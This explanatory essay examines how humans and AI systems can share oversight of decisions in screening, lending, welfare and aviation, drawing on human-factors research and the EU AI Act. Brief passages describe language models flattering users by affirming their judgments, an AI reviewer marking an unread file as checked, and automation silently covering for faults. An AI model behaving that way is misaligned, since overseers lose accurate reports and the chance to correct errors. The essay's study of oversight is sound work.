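# How a human and an AI should share the oversight of high-stakes decisions: tasks, displays and handovers

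## What joint oversight means and how it can fail

In joint oversight, a human and an AI system both check the same stream of decisions, and either can stop or change a decision. A hospital may have a radiologist and an AI system read the same X-rays. A bank may have a loan officer and a program review the same loan offers. A software company may have an engineer and an AI reviewer oversee an AI agent, which is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself. The hope is that each partner will catch some of the mistakes the other misses.

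In breast-cancer screening, for example, many countries use double reading, in which two readers judge each mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) and decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, simulated this process with the mammograms of 220 women. Either an AI system or a radiologist read the images first, and then a second reader, always a radiologist, read them with the first reader's marks visible. In one case, the AI boxed a harmless spot in the right breast and missed a cancer in the left, which the second reader found. In another, a radiologist read first and missed a lesion that the second reader found. But in a third case, the AI boxed a cancer in the right breast and a harmless spot in the left, and the second reader dismissed the cancer.

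These outcomes depended partly on choices that the designers made before anyone looked at an image:

- Who checks what? The second reader went over every case, including those in which the first reader had marked nothing.
- What does each partner see? The second reader saw the first reader's boxes, and in half of the cases also learned whether a person or a machine had drawn them.
- How does a case pass from one partner to the other? It passed once, and the second reader's word was final, with no third person to settle a disagreement.

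Second readers in the Strasbourg simulation overturned the AI's wrong opinions more readily than a colleague's, which casts doubt on the common claim that an AI's errors are harder to notice. Testing this claim requires a comparison with pairs of human readers, because they influence each other too. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, a study of the UK's double-reading service, found that readers agreed more often when the first reader was the more experienced and less often when the second was, but it found no harm to the service's results.

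### Terms

*Task division* specifies which partner checks which cases, which steps each one does, and who makes the final decision. The *first reader* judges a case before the *second reader*, who may or may not see the first judgment.

*Instrument visibility* is what each partner can see of the decision, the evidence for it and the other partner's work. The partners seldom see the same things. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, replaced the second human reader with an AI system, using past mammograms from two London screening centres, and had pairs of human readers arbitrate the contested cases. The pairs saw the boxes the AI drew on the images, but no scores. They could also consult a woman's earlier mammograms, where she had any, while the AI analysed only the current ones. In 93 cases the AI recommended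 recalling a woman who had cancer or later developed it, and the pair overruled it. Experts had recorded the cancer's location for 84 of these women, and for 36 of the 84 the AI had failed to mark the right place. A pair looking at a box around healthy tissue had little reason to agree with the AI. The pairs also rightly overruled the AI in 2,307 of the 3,124 cases where it recommended recalling a woman without cancer, so they had good reason to be sceptical.

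*Observability* is how well one partner can tell what the other is doing, and why, while the work is going on. A log that an engineer reads the next morning shows her much of an agent's work, but doesn't give her observability.

Two habits can make a human check fail. *Automation bias* means following a machine's output, or treating the lack of an alert as an all-clear, instead of checking the available evidence, as when someone reading a scan barely looks at it because the software has not marked anything. *Complacency* means checking a system too rarely because it has been reliable, as when a reviewer who has found nothing wrong for months begins to skip files.

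### Counting misses and false alarms

A *miss* is a bad decision that a checker passes. A *false alarm* is a good decision that a checker stops. In screening, the bad decision is an all-clear for a woman with cancer. The following counts are invented and describe a reviewer who checks 1,000 loan offers.

| | Reviewer stops it | Reviewer passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad offers | 8 | 2 (misses) | 10 |
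| Good offers | 99 (false alarms) | 891 | 990 |
| Total | 107 | 893 | 1,000 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of bad decisions that the checker stops, here 8 of 10, or 80%. *Specificity* is the share of good decisions that the checker passes, here 891 of 990, or 90%. The *base rate* is the share of all decisions that are bad, here 1%.

The share of stops that are right depends heavily on the base rate, which is the proportion of offers that are bad. Only 8 of the reviewer's 107 stops are right, about 7%, even though the reviewer is fairly good. If 200 of the 1,000 offers were bad, a reviewer with the same sensitivity and specificity would stop 160 bad offers and 80 good ones, so two stops in three would be right. A colleague who receives these alarms may think the reviewer is poor in the first setting and sound in the second, though the reviewer's skill is the same in both.

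Now a second reviewer with the same error rates joins the first, and either can stop an offer. If their errors are independent, the pair will on average miss 4% of the bad offers instead of 20%, but will also stop 19% of the good ones instead of 10%. If the second reviewer merely copies the first, both rates stay the same. Most real pairs presumably fall somewhere in between.

### Three roles an AI can have

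An AI can be the *system overseen*, meaning that it does the work while a human watches and steps in when needed. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, give the example of a warehouse where robots navigate and pick items by themselves while an operator monitors figures and camera feeds. Aircraft autopilots and software agents usually have this role too.

An AI can be an *adviser*. For example, a judge who receives a computed estimate of a defendant's risk of reoffending still has to decide the sentence, and may ignore the estimate.

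An AI can also be a *fellow overseer*, which checks decisions alongside the human and has some power over them. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) separates a task layer, where the work happens, from an oversight layer, which monitors the work and intervenes. In its example of head scans, the task layer includes an AI tool that highlights suspected bleeding and the radiologist who uses it. The oversight layer includes software that flags possible misdiagnoses and the senior radiologist who audits them. Double reading is close to joint oversight but not a perfect fit, because both readers judge the scan itself rather than an earlier decision.

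A finding about one role may not hold in another because the human is doing a different job. The operator overseeing the robots may have nothing to do for hours, and the main danger is that their attention wanders. The judge is busy with every case, and the danger is seeing the risk score too early. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) points out that a high score makes a judge more likely to rate the risk as high and to notice the facts that fit. A human who works alongside another overseer is tempted to assume that the partner has already looked.

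The measures also differ. Studies of advice count how often the human's final choice is right, while studies of joint oversight need to count the bad decisions that got past both partners and the good ones that either partner stopped. People often follow wrong advice, but that is weak evidence of whether they would reopen a case that an AI had closed. Some findings should apply to joint oversight more readily than others. For example, the influence of an early score depends on the order in which a person sees the information, and that order can be the same in all three roles.

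### Parallel, sequential and sorted checking

Partners who check *in parallel* each record a judgment on the same case before either sees the other's. This exposes their disagreements, so the organisation needs a rule for resolving them, such as having a third person arbitrate. Partners who check *in sequence* take turns, and the second reader usually starts from the first reader's result. This saves time and directs attention to a marked spot, but the second reader may neglect the rest of the image. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* explains that in screening programmes with two readers, the second may or may not know the first one's decision. A second reader who does not know it is in effect reading in parallel, even after the first has finished.

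*Cognitive forcing* makes the human record a judgment before seeing the AI's, which restores some independence to a sequence. Sterz and colleagues report that making people think about a case for themselves first seems to reduce the influence of the AI's answer, but that people are less willing to accept systems that require this.

*Sorting* divides cases between the AI and the human, with a *deferral rule* deciding who judges each one. Sterz and colleagues describe a version in which the AI produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. If the set holds a single answer, the AI decides alone, and otherwise a human chooses. Sorting can save a lot of work, but no human will see the AI's mistakes in the cases it decides alone unless somebody samples those cases later.

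*Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) groups the arrangements in 13 screening studies in a similar way. Its "independent second reader" checks in parallel, and its "gate-keeper" sorts cases. It adds the "concurrent overlay", in which the AI acts as an adviser because its marks appear on the image while the human reads it. Studies commonly combine these arrangements. In the London study, the AI and a human judged separately, and the arbitrating pair then saw both opinions.

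### Handing over control and handing over a case

In a *handover*, one partner transfers control or an open case to the other, along with the information needed to continue. *Escalation* is a handover in which the AI passes a single case to a human because a stated condition is met, such as a loan exceeding a certain sum.

A person who takes over a car or an aircraft while it is moving has to work out what it is doing and what will happen next while the situation keeps changing. Gaube and colleagues therefore make awareness of the situation a requirement for a safe transfer. How much a human can intervene varies even within one car. Baum and Laux describe a car that waits for the driver to confirm a lane change, chooses its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency too fast for any driver to correct it. A human can influence the braking only beforehand, by adjusting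 its settings.

A scan or a loan application does not change while a person reviews it. The danger is that the reviewer is not told why the AI passed the case on, which evidence it used, or what it had already ruled out. An AI agent's action is harder to classify, because a system can hold the action until somebody has looked at it, but the agent may already have done half of the job, and other work may be waiting for the rest.

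Some oversight involves no handover. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) distinguishes four things that developers do with software agents: they set limits in advance, plan the work together with the agent, watch it run, and review the result. According to Baum and Laux, a check can correct a particular decision only if it comes before the decision takes effect, however long that takes. A weekly review can therefore stop a bad loan offer that the bank has not yet sent, while a review ten seconds after a payment can only help with later decisions.

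### Conditions for effective oversight

Adding a human does not by itself reduce errors. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an article for general readers, describes a hypothetical hospital tool called DocBot that is right in 90% of cases, and doctors who are right in 80%. A doctor who overrode DocBot whenever they disagreed would lower the hospital's accuracy to her own 80%. To do better than DocBot, she would have to recognise which of its answers are wrong. Patients may also trust the result more merely because she is there.

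Sterz and colleagues set four conditions for a person whose oversight is to reduce risk:

- *Causal power*: the person can make a relevant difference. A broken stop button gives none.
- *Epistemic access*: the person knows enough about the situation to see the risk and to know what would reduce it.
- *Self-control*: the person can decide on an action and carry it through, which a job too dull for anyone to stay attentive will prevent. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) adds that a threat from someone else can take self-control away as well.
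- *Fitting intentions*: the person wants to reduce the risk and has no stronger interest that points elsewhere. A recruiter whose job is to find the best candidates may be a poor guard against unfair selection if fairness means inviting people who look weaker on paper.

The conditions come from argument, with support from psychology, and Sterz and colleagues leave open how much of each condition is enough. Gaube and colleagues turn the conditions into questions an organisation can ask about a real workplace. Is the relevant information available, does the overseer notice it, and does she interpret it correctly? Does she have the authority and skill to intervene, and is the intervention feasible at that moment?

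Time affects all of these. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave people 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. Motivation declines more slowly. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors who spent three months reviewing an AI learning assistant's chats with students. Even with a better interface, the tutors never became sure that their corrections mattered, because they could not see what happened to those corrections. That cause is not specific to tutoring, although a study of eight tutors on one course is weak evidence about hospitals or banks.

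Baum and Laux set a stricter standard, with the effective oversight required by Article 14 of the EU AI Act in mind. They call the human a gate if the process cannot produce a decision without one, and a switch if the process runs by itself and the human can redirect it. They argue that only a switch can count as oversight, because a person can click "approve" all day without judging anything. This is a fair warning about routine approval, but a radiologist who must read every scan is also a gate, and she may judge each one with care. Joint oversight can take either form. Their requirement that the overseer be able to judge at least partly independently of the system matters more. Long use may erode this independence. In their example, a clinician who has long worked with an early-warning system in intensive care has adopted its way of assessing danger, and uses it even when she overrules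 the system.

All these conditions concern the human. In joint oversight, it also makes sense to ask whether the AI partner can halt a decision or only flag it, and whether it receives the evidence that the human has. The AI in the London study worked without the earlier mammograms that its human partners could consult.

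## Three principles for dividing the work

How much power an AI partner should have, and over which cases, depends on the principle an organisation uses to divide the work. The oldest principle is to give each task to whichever partner does it better. A second is to divide the work according to what the partners need from each other while they work. A third is to keep some decisions with a person who must answer for them, even if a machine would make fewer mistakes. Much of the thinking behind these principles comes from cockpits, control rooms and chemical plants, where a machine did the work and a human watched it, so it needs some adapting before it applies to two partners who check the same decisions.

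### Dividing by capability

The best-known version of the capability principle comes from *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, 1951). Ten American psychologists, with Paul Fitts as editor, wrote the report to plan research on future air traffic control. They listed six things that people seemed to do better than the machines of the time and five that machines seemed to do better.

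| People seemed better at | Machines seemed better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling what is relevant | Reasoning deductively, including calculation |
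| Reasoning inductively | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgment | |

The psychologists did not recommend following the list literally, which would mean automating everything on the right and leaving everything on the left to people. They warned that nobody could foresee what later machines would do, and some left-hand entries are now out of date. Software that reads mammograms perceives patterns, and a program that learns from past loans reasons inductively.

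The report's advice on monitoring bears more directly on oversight than its list does. The psychologists considered four possible systems, ranging from full automation to human controllers with better displays. In one, machines would control the traffic while a human monitored them and took over in emergencies. Fitts and his colleagues thought monitoring was one of the worst jobs for keeping a person alert, because people with little to do become bored and inattentive. They proposed that machines should monitor people instead. For example, equipment should make it impossible for a controller to assign two aircraft to the same block of space. Morris Viteles, who chaired the committee behind the report, noted in its foreword that readers might doubt whether people are such poor monitors, and that experiments could settle the question.

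The list assigns each task wholly to one side. In 1978 the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank replaced this choice with a scale of ten levels of automation. In the version that later authors usually quote, the human does everything at level 1. At level 4 the computer suggests one option, and at level 5 it carries out that option if the human approves. At level 6 the human has a limited time to veto the action before the computer acts. At level 7 the computer acts and then informs the human, and at level 10 it decides everything and ignores the human. The step from level 5 to level 6 is especially important for oversight because the computer no longer needs the human's approval. If a loan officer is away from her desk, a loan offer waits for her at level 5, but at level 6 it goes out when the time for a veto ends.

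Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, added that a single level cannot describe a whole system. They separated four stages of work, each of which designers can automate to a different degree:

- *Acquiring information*: software collects an applicant's payslips and bank statements.
- *Analysing information*: software estimates the risk that the applicant will not repay.
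- *Deciding*: the loan officer chooses whether to let the offer go out.
- *Acting*: software sends the offer or blocks it.

In this example the bank has automated everything except the decision. The officer still depends on the software, because she bases her decision on the documents it collected and the risk it calculated. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore considered more than who performs a stage better when they chose the degree of automation. They looked first at how automation affects the human's workload, awareness of the situation, vigilance and skill, and then at how reliable the machine is and how serious its errors are.

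It is uncertain how well such models predict behaviour in real workplaces. In reply to a critique, Jamieson and Skraaning agreed that these models may not describe what operators of complex systems do. They wanted research to move from constrained, artificial situations to the problems that designers of real workplaces face.

### What the capability principle leaves to the human

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained that when designers automate everything they can, the operator is left with whatever the designers could not think how to automate. These tasks can be an arbitrary collection, and the designers may have given little thought to helping the operator do them. Automation also takes away the easy parts of a job, which can make the difficult parts harder.

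The leftover tasks usually include monitoring, and Bainbridge gave two reasons why people do it badly. One is that even highly motivated people cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens, as vigilance experiments had found. Making the operator keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can replace the watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails.

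The other reason is logical. A computer can make a fully specified decision faster than a person can, weighing more factors by more exact criteria, so the person cannot check in real time that it is following its rules and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. But if the designers brought in the computer because human judgment was not good enough, the person has no sound standard for making that judgment, so Bainbridge concluded that the monitor "has been given an impossible task".

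This argument is strongest when the human and the computer work from the same information and the computer is better at every part of the job. Joint oversight can avoid both conditions. The human may have evidence the AI lacks, as the arbitrating pairs in the London screening study did when they consulted earlier mammograms. The partners may also make different mistakes, so a human check can be useful even when it is less accurate than the AI's. Suppose an AI misses 10% of bad loan offers and an officer misses 20%. If their errors are independent and either can stop an offer, together they miss 2%, because the officer catches four-fifths of the bad offers the AI misses. Real pairs will usually do less well than this.

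As a remedy, Bainbridge also proposed that if a human must monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should reach them by methods, and at a speed, that the human can follow, even if this is technically less efficient. Otherwise a person who disagrees with a result cannot trace where her reasoning and the computer's diverged. Bainbridge also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. Some lists of the Fitts type count gradual decline in performance, rather than sudden failure, as a human strength, but in a machine gradual decline can hide a fault until it is too late to correct.

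Sidney Dekker and David Woods went further in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (2002), a paper named after the list's nickname, which is short for "men are better at, machines are better at". They rejected the "substitution myth", the belief that a machine can take over one of a person's tasks without changing the rest of the work. They argued that people and computers have no fixed strengths and weaknesses to divide up, because each new machine changes what its users are good and bad at.

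Suppose a bank gives its loan officer an AI reviewer that flags suspicious offers. Instead of reading whole files, she now judges flags, which is a different skill, and has to guess what the AI does not flag. After a year she may have read so few ordinary files that she no longer knows what one looks like. The bank meant to automate one step but changed her whole job. Dekker and Woods therefore advised designers to ask how a machine can work well with others, rather than who does what.

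In *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, De Winter and Dodou (2011) defended the list against these critics by treating it as a scientific theory that explains which tasks designers automate, rather than as a method for choosing those tasks. As a theory, it is simple, easy to understand and broadly correct. In aviation, robotics and driving, machines tend to take over routine work while people keep diagnosis and planning.

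De Winter and Dodou added that theories about teamwork between humans and machines are hard to test and do not show an engineer whether to automate a particular function. They also pointed out that the 1951 report had anticipated much of the criticism. It warned that a pilot who relies on the autopilot may lose manual skill, and that a controller who does not know the traffic picture cannot take over sensibly. De Winter and Dodou conceded that some of the 11 statements may no longer hold, and that Fitts himself later called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading".

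This is a good defence of the list's place in history, but it helps a designer less. A theory that predicts what designers usually do cannot show that they were right to do it, and this one predicts the same leftover jobs that Bainbridge criticised. Still, Dekker and Woods' advice to drop the question goes too far, because somebody must decide who does what before a system can be built. A comparison of abilities can supply a first draft of the division. The designer then has to check what job that draft leaves the human, and whether a person could do it for a whole shift.

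### Dividing by interdependence

Gary Klein, David Woods and colleagues tried to say what working well with others would require of a machine. Their paper *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (2004) starts from how people manage shared work and derives four basic requirements:

- *A basic compact*: the partners agree, often without saying so, to pursue a shared goal and to prevent or repair breakdowns in their coordination.
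- *Mutual predictability*: each can anticipate what the other will do well enough to plan around it.
- *Directability*: each can change what the other is doing when priorities or conditions change.
- *Common ground*: they hold enough of the same knowledge and assumptions to understand each other, and keep these up to date.

An AI reviewer can break the compact without bad intent. If it runs out of time on a long file and marks it the same way as a file it has checked, the human will assume it has been read. A human colleague who had to leave halfway through would normally say so. Klein and colleagues therefore argued that machines should make their status and intentions obvious to their teammates, help manage the team's attention, and keep the effort of coordination low.

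Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues turned these ideas into a design method in *Coactive Design* (2014), using robots as their main examples. They reduced the requirements to three questions. What must each partner be able to observe about the other? What must it be able to predict? And how must it be able to direct the other? To answer them, the designer fills in an interdependence table:

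1. Break the job into steps, and list the abilities each step needs.
2. Choose a partner to perform the step, and rate it. It can do the whole step, do it with less than full reliability, contribute with help, or not do it at all.
3. Rate the other partner as a supporter. Its help could make the step faster, could make it more reliable, is required, or is impossible.
4. Swap the roles and rate both partners again.
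5. Write down what the partners must observe, predict and direct for each workable combination.

The table below applies this method to an invented case. A program writes a bank's offers, and a separate AI reviewer and a loan officer check them before the bank sends them.

| Step | AI performs, officer supports | Officer performs, AI supports | What the design must provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the stated income to payslips and bank statements | The AI can do it but misreads some scans. The officer can make it more reliable. | The officer can do it with occasional slips. The AI can make it faster. | The officer sees which page each figure came from and can correct it. |
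| Recognise circumstances the file records badly, such as seasonal work | The AI can contribute, but the officer's help is required. | The officer can do it by phoning the applicant. The AI can save time by suggesting questions. | The officer can predict which applicants the AI will misjudge. She can add a fact and order a new check. |
| Compare the terms with those of similar applicants | The AI can do it. The officer can make it more reliable by asking who counts as similar. | The officer cannot do it across thousands of files. | The officer sees the comparison group and can change it. |
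| Stop the offer | The AI can do it but raises false alarms. The officer can make it more reliable. | The officer can do it but misses some bad offers. The AI can make it more reliable. | Each sees at once what the other has stopped, why, and how long the hold lasts. |

Johnson and colleagues distinguish dependence that is required from dependence that only offers an opportunity. The seasonal worker is an example of the first kind, because the AI cannot finish that step without the officer. The comparison of terms is an example of the second, because, as the table shows, the officer could improve the result if she could see the comparison group. A designer who looked only at ability would give the comparison to the AI and show the officer a green tick, which would hide that group.

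Human attention limits how much of this support is worthwhile. Bainbridge cites a study in which a computer aid made performance worse, because the operator made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to the work. An officer who has to inspect every figure in the income check might do better to read the payslips herself. The ratings in the table are the designer's opinions until somebody tests them. If the officer rarely notices a misread scan, the rating "can make it more reliable" is wrong, and the division of work based on it fails.

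Interdependence poses a further problem for oversight. A robot and its operator usually benefit from sharing what they know, but an officer and an AI who share everything while checking a decision may copy each other's mistakes. *Humans-around-the-loop* (Banks, 2026) cites a study in which leading language models affirmed their users' judgments 49% more often than humans did. That study did not test pairs of overseers, but an AI reviewer with this tendency would be a poor check on an officer who had already given her opinion. The officer and the AI can share the evidence, the status of each case and their reasons for a hold without sharing their verdicts at the start.

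### Dividing by authority

Under the authority principle, the human stays in charge even when the AI is better at a task. *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, an opinion article in Communications of the ACM on lessons from aviation, puts the human in the pilot's seat. The AI may monitor the situation, suggest actions and take over tasks, but the human assigns those tasks, can withdraw them, and has the final responsibility. The article concedes that a machine may be more accurate at some predictions and diagnoses. It argues for human authority because somebody accountable then has a duty to seek out the best information and weigh the consequences outside the model.

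The European Union has written a version of this principle into law. Article 14 of its AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, which include systems for hiring, credit scoring and public benefits, as well as AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. In proportion to the risk, the design must enable the overseers to:

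- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

A separate article requires the organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 14 does not generally require a human to approve each decision, but it is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features. With some exceptions for policing and border control, nobody may act on such a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This makes double reading a legal requirement, and an AI reviewer could assist the two human readers but not replace either of them.

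These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

A law can require a human overseer without ensuring that the person does the job. In the opinion column *AI's human in the loop means you*, McClune (2026) objects that nobody has explained exactly who this person should be or how to enforce the duty. She cites a news report that several contractors hired to grade OpenAI's answers lost their work because they let an AI do the grading.

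Madeleine Clare Elish described a worse outcome in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a badly designed automated system, Elish argued, the nearest human takes the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it, even though that person had little control over what happened. A loan officer with 15 seconds per offer is in this position because her name is on each approval and she will have to answer for mistakes she had no time to find.

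Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, tested how a person's sense of responsibility changes as a machine narrows her choices. Their 274 participants oversaw a delivery drone, shown in videos, and had seven seconds to choose an action in each of ten critical situations. To help them, a second, simulated AI greyed out unsafe actions, so that different groups could choose from six, four, two or one. It always left the right action available, except in the last situation, where every action led to a crash.

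Participants with only one available action, and so no choice to make, were more accurate in the first nine situations than everyone else and felt less responsible for the crash. Accuracy and felt responsibility did not differ significantly among participants with two, four or six actions. The participants were online volunteers without expertise in such tasks, and the AI's filtering was perfect, which no real system can guarantee. Felt responsibility is also different from actual responsibility. Even so, the result is a problem for anyone who wants both a person to be answerable and the decisions to be as accurate as the machine can make them. Faas and colleagues also warn designers against offering pseudo-choices, which keep the human involved in name only.

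### Whether oversight mandates do harm

Ben Green made the most serious case against mandating human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). After surveying 41 policies, he argued that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask, since they follow bad advice, override good advice and add inconsistencies of their own. He also argued that the promise of a human check makes a flawed system look safe enough to use. The agency then adopts an algorithm it might otherwise have rejected, and the blame for its errors shifts to frontline staff. Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and let the public review the plan before they adopt it.

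One reply is that people can check an AI in some settings. The readers in the London study overruled most of the AI's mistaken recalls, though they also overruled some correct ones. But they were specialists who worked in pairs and looked only at contested cases. A caseworker alone with a risk score has no partner and no such filter on cases. The London result therefore shows what a good arrangement can achieve, but it doesn't refute Green's objection to careless mandates.

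Sterz and colleagues' four conditions suggest another reply to the claim that oversight is hopeless. If oversight fails because the overseer lacks power, knowledge, self-control or the right intentions, an organisation can try to supply what is missing. Naming an overseer is still not enough, because the organisation would have to show that its overseers meet the conditions, which is close to Green's own proposal.

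Banks accepts that oversight policies often fail to prevent harm, but thinks researchers and lawmakers have focused too much on one human and one machine. Professionals learn to judge cases by arguing with colleagues, so an overseer who consults an AI instead may gradually lose the expertise she needs. Overseers also need contact with the system's developers and with the people their decisions affect. Banks does not test this theory, but it fits the London study, where the humans who overruled the AI could consult each other.

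Together, these replies support requiring evidence that human oversight works. An organisation can plant known errors among real cases and count how many the overseer catches in the time she normally has. Article 14 calls for effective oversight but does not specify such a test. Until there is one, Green's worry applies to any system whose main safeguard is a person's approval.

### Grades of authority in aviation

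The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) treats authority as a matter of degree. Its 2024 guidance on AI sorts systems into three levels, each with two classes.

| Class | What the AI does | The human's authority |
|---|---|---|
| 1A: augmentation | Helps to gather and analyse information | Full |
| 1B: cognitive assistance | Helps to choose a decision or action | Full |
| 2A: cooperation | Carries out tasks under a division fixed in advance | Full |
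| 2B: collaboration | Works with the human on a shared goal, and the two can re-divide tasks as they go | Partial |
| 3A and 3B: advanced automation | Decides and acts largely or wholly by itself | Limited in 3A, none in 3B |

EASA reserves the term "human-AI teaming" for level 2. The two classes within that level differ in more than the AI's capability, because collaboration also requires the human and the AI to share an awareness of the situation and communicate enough to adjust the plan together. These requirements include much of what Klein and colleagues asked for.

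The classes describe AI that helps to operate aircraft or manage traffic, so they fit overseers only by analogy. If an AI always reads a scan second, under fixed rules, the arrangement resembles cooperation. If an AI reviewer and an engineer watch a software agent together and keep re-dividing the work, it resembles collaboration, and the engineer has given up some control. An organisation that moves from the first arrangement to the second should decide beforehand which decisions the human must still make herself.

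### A case on which the principles disagree

In another invented example, a welfare office uses software that proposes to stop 60 people's benefits each day on suspicion of fraud. An AI reviewer and a caseworker check the proposals before any payment stops. In tests, the AI reviewer is wrong in 5% of cases and the caseworker in 12%. Her eight-hour day gives her eight minutes per case.

If the office divided the work by capability, the AI reviewer would decide all 60 cases except those whose files it cannot read, which would go to the caseworker. If the office divided it by interdependence, it would take into account that she can phone a claimant and learn that a suspicious deposit was a refund from a landlord. The AI would search the records and suggest the question most likely to settle the case, and she would phone the claimant, which takes her 20 minutes in all. If the office divided the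 work by authority, she would decide every case, because a person should answer for taking away someone's income. But with eight minutes per case, she could not phone anybody and would probably become a moral crumple zone, blamed for mistakes she had little chance to prevent.

The office can combine these answers because the two mistakes do unequal harm. If the AI reviewer wrongly drops a case, the office loses money that it may recover later, but a claimant whose payment is wrongly stopped may be unable to pay the rent. The office can therefore reasonably let the AI drop cases by itself, with a person checking a sample afterwards, and require the caseworker to decide before any payment stops.

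Suppose the AI drops 30 of the 60 cases. The other 30 would take the caseworker ten hours, so she can decide 24 in a day, and the remaining six join the queue. Those claimants should keep receiving their money while they wait. The office can hire a second caseworker, propose stopping fewer payments or accept the delay. If it tells her to work faster, she will have to give up the phone calls, which are her main advantage over the AI.

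## Why a partner's errors are noticed or missed

Joint oversight depends on each partner noticing when the other is wrong, however the work is divided. People often claim that this is harder when the partner is an AI, because a machine, unlike a colleague, doesn't show signs of trouble. The theory behind this claim comes from cockpits and ships' bridges. In that theory, the partners who check each other are human, and the machines are mostly autopilots and displays that people oversee or use.

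### The autopilot and the first officer

Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, illustrated the contrast with two thought experiments. An airline captain hands control either to the autopilot or to the first officer, who flies by hand, and a fault then begins to pull the aircraft slowly to one side. The autopilot compensates without any signal, so the crew will notice the fault only by chance. The first officer also compensates, but will probably remark that the correction keeps growing and wonder why, which gives the captain a reason to look for the cause.

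Norman, a cognitive scientist, drew on real cases, including a China Airlines 747 whose outer right engine slowly lost power in 1985. The autopilot held the aircraft steady until it could no longer compensate. By then the crew had too little time to work out what was wrong, and the aircraft rolled and dived 31,500 feet (about 9,600 metres) before they regained control.

In another case the crew found the fault in time. A three-engine airliner had just levelled off at 35,000 feet when the second officer, who managed its systems, noticed that the fuel level in tank 3 was falling, although he was feeding all three engines from tank 2. He did not know why, but he told the captain, who sent him into the cabin to look at the wing. While he was gone, the captain noticed that the control wheel was turned to the right, and told the first officer to switch off the autopilot and check. The aircraft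 tended to roll, which confirmed that it was out of balance. The second officer returned and reported that a large amount of fuel was streaming from the wing. The imbalance had reached about 2,000 pounds (900 kilograms).

The autopilot had been correcting for the imbalance by turning the control wheel, in plain view of the crew. Neither pilot noticed until after the second officer spoke up. While writing the paper, Norman took part in an informal repeat of the incident in a NASA simulator. The second officer again missed the wheel, even though he had read the report on the original flight. Normal cockpit work had drawn his attention elsewhere, and the turned wheel was not conspicuous.

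Bainbridge had described the mechanism a few years earlier in *Ironies of Automation*. Automatic control can hide a failure by counteracting its effects, so that the trend does not become apparent until it is beyond control. As a boiler slowly fails, for example, a heating system can keep the house at 20 degrees by running the boiler longer each day. Anyone who watches only the thermometer will see nothing wrong until the boiler can no longer keep up.

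The same thing could happen in an office. Suppose a bank's scanner is wearing out, and an AI reviewer infers the unreadable figures on payslips from other documents. A clerk doing the same job would soon complain about the scanner, but the AI fills in the figures without reporting the problem. The loan officer keeps seeing complete forms while more and more of the figures are guesses.

Norman blamed the design of automation rather than automation itself. An engineer asked to build a device that keeps an aircraft level has finished once it does, even if it gives the crew no information. Adding alarms is a poor remedy because each instrument then sounds its own buzzer at its own threshold, leaving the crew with many unreliable warnings. Norman wanted continual feedback, the kind colleagues give each other in conversation, but he admitted that nobody knew how to build it. A programmer could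 easily write a warning for a growing correction or a falling fuel level, but the next fault would involve a different system and a slightly different anomaly.

The thought experiments are plausible, but they are not evidence, and Norman said he was still planning to test them formally. The fuel leak supports them only in part. Two human pilots sat in front of the turned wheel without noticing it, and a third person, who was watching different instruments, helped by mentioning a puzzle he could not explain. Some evidence suggests that such remarks matter. Segal (1994), in *Effects of Checklist Interface on Non-verbal Crew Communications*, cites an analysis of cockpit voice recordings in which crews that commented more on the state of the flight made fewer errors of certain types in handling the aircraft's systems. But better crews may simply talk more, so the comments may not have prevented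 the errors.

### How navigation teams catch mistakes

Edwin Hutchins, another cognitive scientist, studied ship navigation teams, whose members check each other's work all day. In *Navigating US Navy Ships*, he recalls that he was a navigator himself and went to sea on a series of ships to watch teams navigate from the bridge. *Learning from Error* (Seifert and Hutchins, 1989) reported that these teams made surprisingly many errors but caught and corrected nearly all of them themselves.

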